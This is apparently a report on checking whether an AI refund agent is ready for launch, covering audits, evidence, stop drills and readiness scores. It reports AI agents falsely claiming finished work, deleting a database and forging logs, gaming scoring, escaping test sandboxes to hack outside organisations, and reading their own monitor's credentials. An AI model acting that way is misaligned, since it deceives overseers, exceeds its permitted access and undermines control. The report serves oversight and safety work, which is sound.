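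This is a small demonstration using four records that are not a representative sample, and Solozobov chose the required items himself without validating them. Two of the twelve checks concern information that doesn't come from the agent's run. A high score means the records are fairly complete, but the agent may still have made the wrong decision. Even so, the list of properties is a useful guide to what the shop should store. With the original messages, photos and policy version, the owner could regrade all 2,995 cases without running the agent again.

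### Why the agent's own report is not evidence

An agent usually ends a task by reporting that it has finished. Ng and colleagues collected 32 public cases, one of them disputed, in which an agent or model claimed that its work was correct or complete when it wasn't. In 13 cases, the model had made something up, such as the six court decisions that a New York lawyer cited in a brief. The work was broken in eight cases and only partly finished in four. Five cases involved harmful side effects, and in two the model had exploited the way its work was scored.

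They also identified the least evidence that would have exposed each false claim:

| Evidence needed | Cases |
|---|---|
| Looking up a cited source | 8 |
| A log of what happened | 8 |
| Running tests | 7 |
| Human approval | 5 |
| The state of an outside system | 3 |
| A screenshot | 1 |

The collection contains only false claims, so it can't show how often agents make them. Checking the result also wouldn't always have prevented the damage, because if an agent has already deleted a database, a check can only reveal the loss.

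Ng and colleagues distinguish hard evidence, which a program can check against an outside source without trusting the model, from soft evidence, which depends on what the model wrote. A payment provider's record that $60 reached a customer is hard evidence. If the agent reports that a photo shows a broken lamp, that is soft evidence, because an agent that misread the photo will probably repeat the mistake in its report. Asking the agent to explain itself doesn't solve this, since the explanation comes from the same model.

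Most agent products collect hard evidence but don't require it. Of the 12 public systems that Ng and colleagues examined, 11 recorded the output of the agent's tools, but only two had a documented rule requiring the agent to supply evidence before its work counts as complete. One was GitHub's coding agent, and the other was OSWorld, which is a benchmark rather than a product.

The agent must not be able to edit its own records either. In one of the incidents, a coding agent deleted a database and created false logs to hide the deletion. Ng and colleagues propose giving each log entry a hash, a short code computed from the entry and the previous entry's hash. Changing an old entry makes all the later hashes wrong. But an agent that can rewrite the whole log can also recompute the hashes, so the shop should regularly save the latest hash somewhere the agent can't access.

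## What audits add, and who should do them

So far the refund agent's owner has relied on tests that her own team designed, ran and graded, and the team wants to launch. An auditor who had no part in building the agent can check the shop's documents to see what the shop has committed to, or check the agent and its test evidence to see whether it met the readiness claim before launch. The auditor can also check a sample of refunds paid to real customers to see how often the agent makes errors in real use, but this finds errors only after the shop has paid.

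### Auditing the documents

Reading documents is the cheapest audit. The auditor would read the refund policy, the readiness claim, the test plan and the instructions for stopping the agent, looking for gaps and vague promises. An auditor could later check whether the owner kept a promise such as "We will pause the agent after three forbidden refunds in a week", but "We may pause the agent if errors rise" is too vague to check because it allows the owner to do nothing.

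Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the published frameworks of 12 AI companies in this way. They did the work at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They adapted 65 criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each from 0% (the framework doesn't mention it) to 100% (exemplary). Phrases like "may consider" scored lower than firm commitments. The last column of the table combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion.

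| Part of the framework | Median score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Anthropic scored highest overall with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. Almost no company described how it would look for kinds of risk it had not already listed, and seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. A company could score three times the median by adopting the measures its competitors already promise.

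The scores are low partly because the researchers deliberately set an ambitious standard. The scores also cover only what a company has written down. A company could set a danger threshold far too high and still get credit for having one. It could also break its promises, as xAI did when it released its Grok 4 model without a report on its evaluations, despite having committed in its framework to sharing the results. Rankings also depend heavily on what the assessor counts. Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind here, 21% to 20%, while AI Lab Watch, a rating project that considers a wider range of evidence, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

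SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The researchers disclose this, but a reader may reasonably put less weight on that score. Anthropic's score is out of date because the company released a new version of its policy in February 2026.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, an earlier proposal by Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), separates the question of whether a framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it from the question of whether the company will follow it. Outsiders can grade the first from the text, but the second is much harder to judge without confidential records and interviews with staff. An auditor who reads only the refund agent's documents might find that nobody has defined "damaged", but can't tell whether the agent follows the definition if there is one.

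### Auditing the agent and its test evidence

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that independent auditors use non-public information to check the safety claims of companies that develop the most capable models. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much a reader can rely on an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the auditor could still miss |
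|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model through its programming interface, with safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Also samples of training and test logs, safety documents, incident records and interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
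| AAL-3, high | Years | All models, including their internal workings, with authority to examine any decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, the hardware and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of tests produced no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor would also rerun some of the company's own tests and check that the model under audit is the one customers use.

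In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as achievable and the peak of current practice. They thought that, with enough investment, AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026, AAL-3 possibly in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI systems and would benefit if companies bought more audits.

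A shop that would lose about $5,200 a year at its target error rate can't justify spending $300,000 on an audit, but it can use the same methods. An auditor could confirm that version 3.2 is the version actually running, then regrade some of the 2,995 test cases. If the test harness had wrongly marked ten forbidden refunds as correct, regrading 100 random cases would have about a 29% chance of finding at least one of them, and regrading 300 would have about a 65% chance.

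An audit, like a test result, goes out of date when the agent changes. Brundage and colleagues want each audit to list the conditions it depends on, and any certificate to lapse when one of those conditions changes.

Their proposal doesn't cover companies that only use other people's models, but they argue that an audit of such a company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the model. That seems too strict for a refund agent, because the owner can measure its error rate without knowing how the vendor trained the model. Auditing the vendor would help with what the owner can't easily see, such as whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

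Brundage and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart found safety problems in models before release, and that the developers then fixed them. When Apollo Research reviewed GPT-6 Astra, it warned against inferring much from the low rates of misbehaviour it had measured. An auditor could give the shop a similar warning if the test photos were much easier to judge than real ones.

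### Checking a sample of live refunds

Suppose the agent pays 1,000 refunds in a week, ten of them forbidden, and an auditor checks 100 at random. The chance that the sample misses all ten is

900/1000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991, or about 35%.

The auditor therefore has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one. If only one refund is bad, the chance is 10%.

| Bad refunds among 1,000 | Chance that a sample of 100 includes one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
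|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 950 |
| 5 | 41% | 450 |
| 10 | 65% | 258 |
| 50 | More than 99% | 57 |

A weekly sample of 100 refunds is good at detecting a fault that affects many customers, but it gives little evidence about whether the agent meets the owner's target of 1 in 1,000. If all 100 refunds are fine, she can be 95% confident only that the week contained fewer than 29 bad ones. She needs about 30 weeks of samples with no bad refunds to collect the 2,995 cases that support her claim, and the agent and the policy would have to stay the same throughout.

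These figures assume that the auditor recognises every bad refund in the sample. An auditor who recognises 80% of them would detect at least one of the ten in about 57% of weeks instead of 65%. The auditor should also spread the checks over the week. If a broken database link makes every refund wrong, the first check will reveal it, so the shop's loss depends on how soon that check happens.

The owner can improve the odds by checking risky refunds more often. Suppose 300 of the week's refunds depend on a customer's photo, and all ten bad ones are among them. If she checked 100 of those 300 at random, she would find at least one bad refund about 98% of the time. But she would miss any errors among the other 700, so she should reserve part of the sample for refunds chosen at random from the whole week. She could also sample refusals to see whether the agent is turning away customers who deserve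 refunds.

If each check takes three minutes, 100 checks take five hours. That time may well cost more than the $100 a week the shop would lose at exactly its target rate. The main benefit of checking is early warning that the rate has risen, so the owner could reasonably check fewer refunds after a long clean period and more after a change.

### Approving every refund instead

A clerk who approves each refund before payment may stop reading carefully after a few hundred good ones, even though this check could in principle stop every bad one. Ghanem (2026) hypothesizes in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that, when there are many actions, auditing a sample of what a machine does within fixed limits will achieve a higher "effective catch rate" than approving each action. He reports no new experiment and relies mainly on earlier research showing that people, including experts, check automation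 less when it is usually reliable.

If the catch rate means the share of all errors that someone catches, the hypothesis is a strong one. An audit of 10% of refunds catches about 10% of the bad ones at best. A bored clerk who notices only 20% of them still catches twice as many, and does so before the money leaves. Sampling catches more if approval has come to catch almost nothing, or if one discovery exposes many other errors. The second case is quite plausible for refunds, since a single forged photo could lead the shop to everyone else who used the same forgery.

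Some measured evidence suggests that people become less demanding as they review more of AI agents' work. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. The reviewers approved the code in 30.1% of their earlier reviews and 36.8% of their later ones. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general.

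Yu and colleagues think habit explains this best, but they didn't measure the code's quality, and more approvals would be reasonable if the agents had improved. Fewer comments are also weak evidence of carelessness, because reviewers usually have less to say about changes they approve. The researchers tracked reviewers' growing experience with agents, not the number of reviews per day, so the study doesn't directly test Ghanem's hypothesis. They also didn't plant known errors and count how many the reviewers caught.

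People can also stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and finds that weaknesses in human approval contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the agent's actions went through on automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt told the user too little, for example by showing a script's name but not what the script would do. The refund agent's request to "approve $60 for order 4417" would be just as uninformative without the photo and the delivery date.

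*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who gets tired. In one version, the reviewer judges the first 25 actions perfectly, then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further action until reliability reaches 20%. When the software sent this reviewer all 125 actions in the test set, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the 64% of actions it rated riskiest and allowed the rest, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. Turan acknowledges that the pattern follows from the assumed fatigue and that only a study of real reviewers could confirm it.

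Because the evidence is so thin, the owner should test her own clerks. Ghanem, like Hsu and colleagues, suggests planting known errors among the cases. He also suggests that reviewers record their own judgement before they see the machine's. It might make sense for the shop to have a clerk approve the few refunds that look most suspicious, and to audit a sample of the rest.

### Who should do the audit

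The right auditor depends on who has to believe the result. The owner wants an accurate answer for her own decision, so a clerk from another department who doesn't report to the agent's team may be enough. An insurer has less reason to trust that clerk. Brundage and colleagues don't count a company's internal audit team as independent for this purpose.

Payment is a common source of bias. Before its collapse, the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. The firm had a reason to keep its client happy, and it was checking work it had helped to design. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's fee should never depend on the findings, but that this isn't enough, because the auditor may still hope for the next contract. The money could instead come from an insurer, a regulator's fund or a levy on the industry. The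 researchers found little evidence on how well these alternatives work and don't recommend a particular one. In the shop, the finance department could pay for the audit out of its own budget.

The auditor should also choose the sample. If the agent's team picks the 100 refunds, it may unintentionally favour cases with tidy records, which are probably the easiest. The auditor should draw the refunds at random from the payment provider's records after the agent has paid them, since the agent's log might be incomplete. If the team withholds records without a good reason, the auditor should treat that as a bad sign, as financial auditors do.

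Publishing the results is a problem mainly for audits of large developers. Evaluators usually work under confidential contracts that can restrict what they disclose, and they rely on the developer's goodwill for access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues would let a company correct factual mistakes in a draft and put its objections on record. The public could then get a summary while the board gets the full report. The shop's auditor should likewise report to both the owner and the owner's superior, because the owner may be under pressure to launch.

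Another AI model could audit all 1,000 refunds each week at little cost, but a forged photo that fools the agent may fool the auditor too. Ghanem measures this by dividing the auditor's miss rate on the agent's own errors by its miss rate on errors that someone else planted. A ratio of 1 means the agent and the auditor fail independently. If the auditor misses 40% of the agent's forbidden refunds but only 10% of planted ones, the ratio is 4, and testing the auditor only on planted errors would make it look much better than it is.

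Buying the auditing model from a different vendor doesn't guarantee a low ratio, because vendors train their models on much of the same public data. The shop also can't calculate the ratio until someone else has found errors the agent made, so it would still need people to check a sample.

### Laws and pledges

Some governments have started to turn developers' promises into obligations. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to undergo independent evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and Meta had not signed by January 2026. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual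 audits from 2028, and California legislators introduced AB 1405 in 2025 to create a register of AI auditors.

Developers have also made voluntary commitments. In September 2026, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Later that month, both joined four other technology companies in signing a White House accord that covers internal controls and an external auditor, but no one can enforce it in court. Embedded evaluators might get the access that AAL-2 requires, or more, depending on the terms of their work. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their frameworks in later versions without a clear justification. The pledges will therefore be worth more if the companies publish the evaluators' terms.

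Most of these measures concern the developers of the largest models. A shop that buys an agent will probably have to arrange its own audits, and it can start by asking the vendor for any outside review of the underlying model.

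## Testing in drills whether people can notice, stop and undo a failure

An auditor may find that the agent has started paying forbidden refunds, but by then the money has left. The shop's total loss depends on how quickly someone notices the fault, how quickly the agent stops, and how much of the damage the shop can undo. The owner can use drills, or rehearsed failures, to measure:

- time to notice, from the first bad action until someone with the authority to stop the agent knows about it
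- time to stop, from that moment until the agent's last action
- the number of actions the agent takes after the stop command
- the share of bad actions that the shop manages to undo.

### What a delay costs

The shop receives about 6 requests an hour. Suppose a broken link to the policy database makes the agent pay every request, and every payment is wrong. Before the shop recovers any money, its maximum loss is

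6 × (hours to notice + hours to stop) × $100.

The table assumes that the agent stops as soon as someone notices.

| Time to notice | Requests affected | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6 | $600 |
| 4 hours | 24 | $2,400 |
| 1 day | About 140 | $14,000 |
| 1 week | Up to 1,000 | $100,000 |

The hourly figure is an average, and the agent can process requests much faster than customers send them. If the system is down for eight hours, about 50 requests will be waiting when it restarts, and a faulty agent could pay them all within minutes. The scaffold could prevent this by limiting refunds per hour.

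Few customers will report a refund they shouldn't have received, so a clerk will have to look for the fault. Suppose the agent pays 6 refunds an hour, and a clerk checks a random one in ten immediately after payment and recognises every bad one. On average, the shop will pay ten bad refunds before it notices the fault, including the one the clerk finds. This average is the same whether the fault affects every refund or only 1 in 100, but the clerk would need less than two hours to find it in the first case and about a week in the second.

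### The stop drill

A stop drill tests whether the agent stops when someone tells it to. The shop could run it like this:

1. Run the agent in a copy of the shop's systems, with the payment provider in test mode, and send it requests at the rate of a busy hour.
2. Choose a moment when work is unfinished. One refund should be waiting for approval, one payment should be on its way, and one request should need several actions.
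3. Ask the clerk on duty to stop the agent without help from its developers, and record when the clerk gives the command.
4. Count the payments that reach the provider after the command. Use the provider's records, because the agent's status page may show "stopped" while a payment is still going out.
5. Wait longer than the slowest payment could take. Then restart the agent and check that it pays nobody twice and pays no refund that the clerk rejected.

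A proof can show that the scaffold makes no payments after it receives a stop command, but the clerk still has to find the button that sends the command. The shop should therefore hold some drills at night or at the weekend, with whoever is on duty.

Ten successful drills in a row show, at 95% confidence, only that the stop fails less than about 26% of the time. To show a failure rate below 5%, the shop would need 59 successful drills in a row. The shop can automate the technical part of the drill and run that hundreds of times, but it will probably never have as much evidence about how its clerks respond.

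### How often stop functions fail

Developers usually build a scaffold from an agent framework, a software library with functions for approving, cancelling and timing out an agent's actions. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tests whether these functions work in six open-source frameworks: LangGraph 1.2.7, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js 1.4.7, LlamaIndex Workflows 0.14.23, Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0, OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 and CrewAI 1.15.1. It counts an action as carried out once the tool can no longer undo it on its own, for example when a payment request has gone through.

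Each function failed in at least two frameworks:

| Function | What a user would expect | Where it failed | Where it worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Nothing that needs approval happens during the pause | All five frameworks that have it | None |
| Rejection | A rejected action never happens | The same five | None |
| Resuming after a pause | No action happens twice | LangGraph, LangGraph.js | LlamaIndex, Microsoft, OpenAI |
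| Cancellation | No action happens after the cancellation | All six, for at least some tools | LangGraph, Microsoft and OpenAI, for tools that Python can interrupt |
| Timeout | No action happens after the deadline | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, Microsoft, CrewAI | LlamaIndex, OpenAI |

CrewAI doesn't appear in the first two rows because it only lets a person review an action afterwards. Khan claims that users would expect more from functions with these names. He doesn't call every failure a bug, since some may be deliberate design choices.

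The approval failure is the most serious for a shop. The pause holds up only one part of the agent's work, so other actions started in the same step still go through. If one of those is a refund, a clerk who clicks "reject" a second later is too late to stop it. Khan generated 1,000 random workflows in LangGraph and found that all 577 actions in the same step as the pause went through, while none of the 694 later actions did.

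He then had four AI models plan the actions in LangGraph. In 215 of 1,200 runs (18%), an action went through while the agent was paused for approval. This happened in 133 of 300 runs with GPT-4o, 56 with Llama 3.3 70B, 26 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and none with a DeepSeek model. Whenever a model started the actions together, the framework let them through. The results differed only because some models did this more often than others, and the DeepSeek model never did it.

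The 18% comes from repeated runs of three tasks that Khan chose because they tended to trigger the problem, so it is not an everyday rate. In customer-service tasks from a public benchmark, the models mostly took consequential actions one at a time. But when Khan gave GPT-4o tasks with two independent consequential steps, such as deploying software and notifying people, the model started both at once in all 500 runs. Paying a refund and emailing the customer is the same kind of task.

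Khan's fix, SoundGate, is a separate program that every action must pass through. It holds an action until someone decides on it, refuses it after a rejection or a stop, and refuses duplicates. With SoundGate, no action went through during a pause in any of the 1,200 runs, and each action was delayed by about a millisecond. If SoundGate is down, the agent should make no payments.

The repair works only if the agent has no other route to the payment system, and SoundGate can't recall a payment it has already released. Khan also designed both the repair and the test. He checked a mathematical model of SoundGate's logic, which helped reveal a defect that ordinary testing had missed, and compared the program with the model over 12 million operations without finding a difference. These checks are good evidence about the program's logic, but the shop should still run its own stop drills. It could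 also ask the payment provider for a way to block the agent's account, which wouldn't depend on the framework.

### The rollback drill

In a rollback drill, the team has to find and reverse what the agent did before it was stopped. Beforehand, the drill leader has the agent make 24 forbidden refunds, as many as in a four-hour fault, to accounts the shop controls. The leader mixes them with 200 legitimate ones and keeps a list of which is which. The leader tells the team only what it would know in a real case, for example that the agent has been paying late requests since about noon.

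The team first lists the refunds it believes are bad, and the leader compares that list with the true list. The team then tries to reverse each refund. Finally, it restores the last good version of the agent and tests it before giving it work again.

Suppose the team finds 22 of the 24 refunds, cancels 9 that the provider hasn't sent yet, and recovers 4 others. It has undone 13 of 24, or 54%, and the remaining loss is at most $1,100. The leader should divide by 24 instead of 22, because a refund that nobody finds is also a loss. Reversing a legitimate refund by mistake counts as a new error.

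Employees who play customers will return the money when asked, but real customers may not. The shop could estimate a more realistic recovery rate from clerks' past mistakes. It could also hold each refund for 24 hours so that it can cancel all the refunds from a fault it notices within a day, though honest customers would wait a day longer.

Money is only part of the clean-up. The agent may have marked orders as settled or emailed customers promising a refund, and restoring an old version of the software won't correct either. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created.

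### The full incident exercise

A full exercise tests the whole response, including whether anyone notices. It takes more preparation:

1. Someone outside the agent's team, such as the finance manager, chooses a fault and a secret start time within the next month. The finance manager also sets a time when the exercise will end, whatever happens.
2. At the start time, forbidden refunds begin to appear in the shop's normal records. The money goes to accounts that the shop controls.
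3. An observer records when the first sign appears in the logs, when the first person sees it, when someone with the authority to stop the agent learns of it, when that person gives the command, and when the last payment leaves.
4. The team reverses the refunds and drafts the messages it would send to customers, the payment provider and the insurer.
5. The owner decides whether the agent may resume, and writes down her evidence that the cause is gone.

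If nobody notices the failure within 48 hours, the observer should record the time to notice as "more than 48 hours". Leaving that drill out of the average would make the team look faster than it is.

*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (Raftari, 2026) suggests comparing the shortest time in which an agent can do harm with the time needed to raise an alert, make a decision and stop the agent. A refund takes seconds, so no clerk can stop the first bad one. Only a limit set beforehand, such as the $100 cap, reduces that loss. The drill estimates how many more bad refunds will follow before someone stops the agent.

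Raftari also recommends agreeing on stop conditions in advance, because people may otherwise debate at length whether a problem is serious enough to stop. He expects this to shorten the time between detecting a failure and containing it, but he has not yet tested it. The owner could easily test it by running some exercises with a written rule, such as "three forbidden refunds in a day means stop", and others without one.

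### The incidents of 2026 as unplanned tests

In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google reached real organisations' systems without permission. These incidents show how long developers took to notice that limits had failed. The table lists detection and disclosure separately because a company that is quick at one can be slow at the other.

| Incident | Happened | Developer noticed | Became public |
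|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July, connected to Hugging Face on 20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI: Medicare statistics portal in Australia | 18 June | By 12 August | September |
| Anthropic: three organisations | April or later | By 30 July, in a review of past tests | 30 July |
| Anthropic: a fourth incident | January | By 9 September, after the first review missed it | 9 September |
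| Google: three organisations | May | Exact date unclear; a notification followed in late July | September |

The Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's technical report, and the Anthropic and Google dates come mostly from Raftari. An Anadolu Agency report from July 2026 dates Anthropic's faulty tests back to April.

OpenAI received the decisive alert eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began. Hugging Face noticed first and announced the intrusion on 16 July. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained. Once OpenAI made the connection, it told the public within a day.

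Both steps were slow in the Medicare portal incident. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found the incident in a review it started after the Hugging Face attack. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August, up to 55 days after it happened, but didn't email the Australian government until 10 September. The news then took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office. A shop can avoid this last delay by including its real contacts in the drill and checking that someone reads the message.

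At the rate the refund agent handles requests, a fault lasting eight days would affect about 1,140 requests and cost up to $114,000. A fault lasting 55 days would affect about 7,900 requests and cost up to $790,000.

OpenAI's eight days also leave out earlier events. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) fairly describes the company's own account. In late May, an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty traced it to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found a serious compromise and fixed part of the problem, but their leaders didn't know how significant the earlier signs were. The tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. The observer in a full exercise should therefore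 record separately when someone first sees a sign and when someone with authority understands it.

Stopping the agents took time as well. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving that family of models. On 29 July, it shut down another version it had since found. A shop could stop its main refund agent and forget a copy that answers emails, so a stop drill should begin with a list of every copy that can issue refunds.

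OpenAI has since changed its rule for the most severe alerts. It now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company also aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. If the shop met both targets, about 6 requests would go through in the combined hour, costing up to $600.

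OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after it knew about this attack, so the claim is weaker evidence that the monitoring would catch a different one. OpenAI already had similar monitors at the time, but they didn't run on these tests. The owner should check that her own alerts cover every place where the agent works.

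Reviews after the fact can also miss failures, as the Anthropic case shows. The company's first review covered 141,006 test sessions and found three incidents, but it left out some sessions, one of which contained a fourth. The owner could plant a few bad refunds in old records to check whether a review finds them.

These incidents are only a rough guide to what a shop should expect. Most happened in cybersecurity tests with some safeguards switched off, and a refund is much simpler to check than a network intrusion. But the list includes only incidents that someone eventually noticed, so the true average delay may be longer. Much of the evidence also comes from the companies involved.

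### What drills miss

Staff who know about a drill watch more closely than usual. Keeping the start time secret helps, but clerks may still recognise the shop's own accounts or hear that a drill is due this month. The owner could compare how long staff take to respond in announced and secret drills. If they take three times as long in the secret ones, they will probably take at least as long as that to respond to a real fault.

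Stopping the agent in a drill also has no real consequences. On the busiest weekend of the year, the same clerk might hesitate because hundreds of customers are waiting. And if every drill contains a real fault, clerks may learn to stop the agent at any alert, which would be disruptive if false alarms are frequent. Some drills should therefore include an alert with a harmless cause, and the observer should count unnecessary stops.

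Drills also test only failures that someone has imagined beforehand. OpenAI had tested the isolated environment its agents got out of, but the agents found weaknesses nobody knew about. The owner can ask an outsider to choose the faults, or base them on near misses at her shop and others. Even so, noticing faults quickly in drills is mainly evidence that people would quickly notice similar faults. The time they take to stop the agent probably carries over better to new faults, because the clerk can press the button without knowing what has gone wrong.

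Most drills involve a single agent, but several agents can fail together. OpenAI had meant most of its agents to work in isolation, but they found ways to exchange messages and divide up the work. METR's independent investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. A shop's agents can fail together even without cooperating. If five shops in a chain use the same refund agent and the same policy database, one broken link affects all five. After four hours, the failure could affect 120 requests and up to $12,000 in refunds, and a single clerk may have to stop all of them.

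Alarms can fail together too. Suppose two alarms each miss 10% of faults. If they fail independently, both will miss the same fault only 1% of the time, but if they read the same incomplete log, they may both miss the same 10%. Raftari warns that extra layers of protection add little when they depend on the same service. The shop can check for such dependence by switching off a shared service, such as the login system, and repeating the stop drill.

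The agent also should not have access to the alarms or the stop button. Axios reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

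## Combining the evidence into one decision

The refund agent's owner may have a proof about the scaffold's limits, 2,995 clean test cases, an auditor's report and the results of several drills. These have no common unit, so she can't add them up. She could convert each into points and combine them into a score, or write an argument in which she states what each piece of evidence supports and what would undermine it.

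### A readiness score

Bousetouane published the ProofAgent Index in July 2026. It combines scores from 0 to 100 on four dimensions:

- Evaluation (E) measures how the agent behaves in ordinary and adversarial tests.
- Context (Q) measures the quality of what surrounds the model, such as its instructions, reference material, tool descriptions and guardrails.
- Compliance (C) measures whether the agent's behaviour and documents satisfy the rules that apply to it.
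- Governance (G) measures whether the organisation has an owner for the agent, an approval process, monitoring and a way to undo mistakes.

With equal weights, the index is the geometric mean of the four:

(E × Q × C × G)^(1/4).

If a deployer weights them differently, the exponent of each dimension becomes its share of the total weight.

One low score pulls a geometric mean down further than an ordinary average. Suppose the refund agent scores 95, 90 and 85 on the first three dimensions but only 40 on governance, because nobody has decided who may stop it. The ordinary average is 77.5. The index, which is the geometric mean, is 73, still well above the minimum of 65 for a favourable verdict in Bousetouane's study. The governance score could fall to 25 without taking the index below 65.

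The index therefore has hard blocks, conditions that forbid release regardless of the other scores. They include a prohibited use, a critical safety failure, a breach of the rules on tools, missing mandatory compliance evidence, and a model too weak for the risk. If any applies, the index can't exceed 64. A dimension without enough evidence also prevents release until someone supplies the evidence.

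The result falls into one of four bands:

| Band | Condition in the study |
|---|---|
| Blocked | A hard block applies |
| Not ready | Below 65 |
| Ready with caveats | At least 65 but below 85 |
| Ready | At least 85, with no hard block |

### What the validation of the index shows

Bousetouane tested the index on 12 configurations: three language models, each tested in healthcare and in finance, with a weak and a full context. The weak context had vague instructions and few guardrails. ProofAgent's own test harness put each configuration through 25 turns of conversation designed to trap it and calculated the index from the results. It then ran 10 turns with different traps to decide whether the configuration passed or failed.

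The study reports an AUC (also called AUROC) of 0.98. Here, AUC measures how well the index ranks failing configurations below passing ones. Eight configurations failed and four passed, which gives 32 pairs of one failing and one passing configuration. The index ranked 31 pairs correctly and tied on one, which counts as half, so the AUC is 31.5/32, or 0.98.

All six configurations with the weak context scored below 57 and failed. These are the six with the full context:

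| Domain and model | E | Q | C | G | Index | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, small model | 48 | 78 | 82 | 78 | 69.95 | Failed |
| Healthcare, small model | 52.04 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 80.00 | Failed |
| Finance, medium model | 96 | 72 | 75 | 79 | 80.00 | Passed |
| Healthcare, medium model | 99 | 88 | 89 | 87 | 90.63 | Passed |
| Finance, newest model | 99 | 87 | 90 | 88 | 90.88 | Passed |
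| Healthcare, newest model | 99 | 89 | 91 | 90 | 92.17 | Passed |

Two configurations scored 80.00, but one of them failed. The failed configuration had excellent context, compliance and governance, but its agent behaved badly. The other configuration's agent behaved well with mediocre support. A manager who saw only the overall score couldn't tell them apart, but the Evaluation column makes the difference obvious. Bousetouane draws a similar lesson and insists that reports show the four dimensions alongside the index.

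The table also undermines his conclusion that adding the other three dimensions to Evaluation improves the prediction, which he supports with a reported AUC of 0.80 for Evaluation alone. Every configuration that passed has an Evaluation score of at least 96, and every one that failed has a score below 53, so the AUC of Evaluation alone should be 1.00. On these data, adding the other dimensions made the ranking slightly worse.

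They may still be worth measuring. The held-out test covers only the agent's behaviour, so it can't measure the value of having someone who can stop the agent. It also provides no evidence about the hard blocks, because the six configurations that triggered one already scored below 65, so the cap of 64 never changed a result.

Twelve cases are enough to show that the index has some relation to the outcome. If it had none, only 2 of 495 equally likely arrangements would rank the cases this well. But the 12 cases are variations on three models, and Bousetouane deliberately weakened the context in half of them. Among the six with the full context, the AUC is 0.94, based on only eight pairs.

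A buyer can't learn from the study how often an agent in the top band fails. All three configurations that reached that band passed the exam, which at 95% confidence shows only that fewer than 63% of such agents would fail. The exam was also short. An agent that made a disqualifying error in 5% of turns would have a 60% chance of completing ten turns without one. The same harness calculated the index and graded the exam, so any kind of error it can't detect would be missing from both.

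A larger test of the same configurations, with 10,000 turns, is more useful to someone trying to improve an agent. The medium and newest models made errors in about 49% of turns with the weak context and under 1% with the full context. The full context combined better instructions, tool descriptions, guardrails and governance documents, so the result doesn't show which of these helped. The turns were all traps, so error rates in ordinary use would presumably be much lower.

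### Claims, evidence and defeaters

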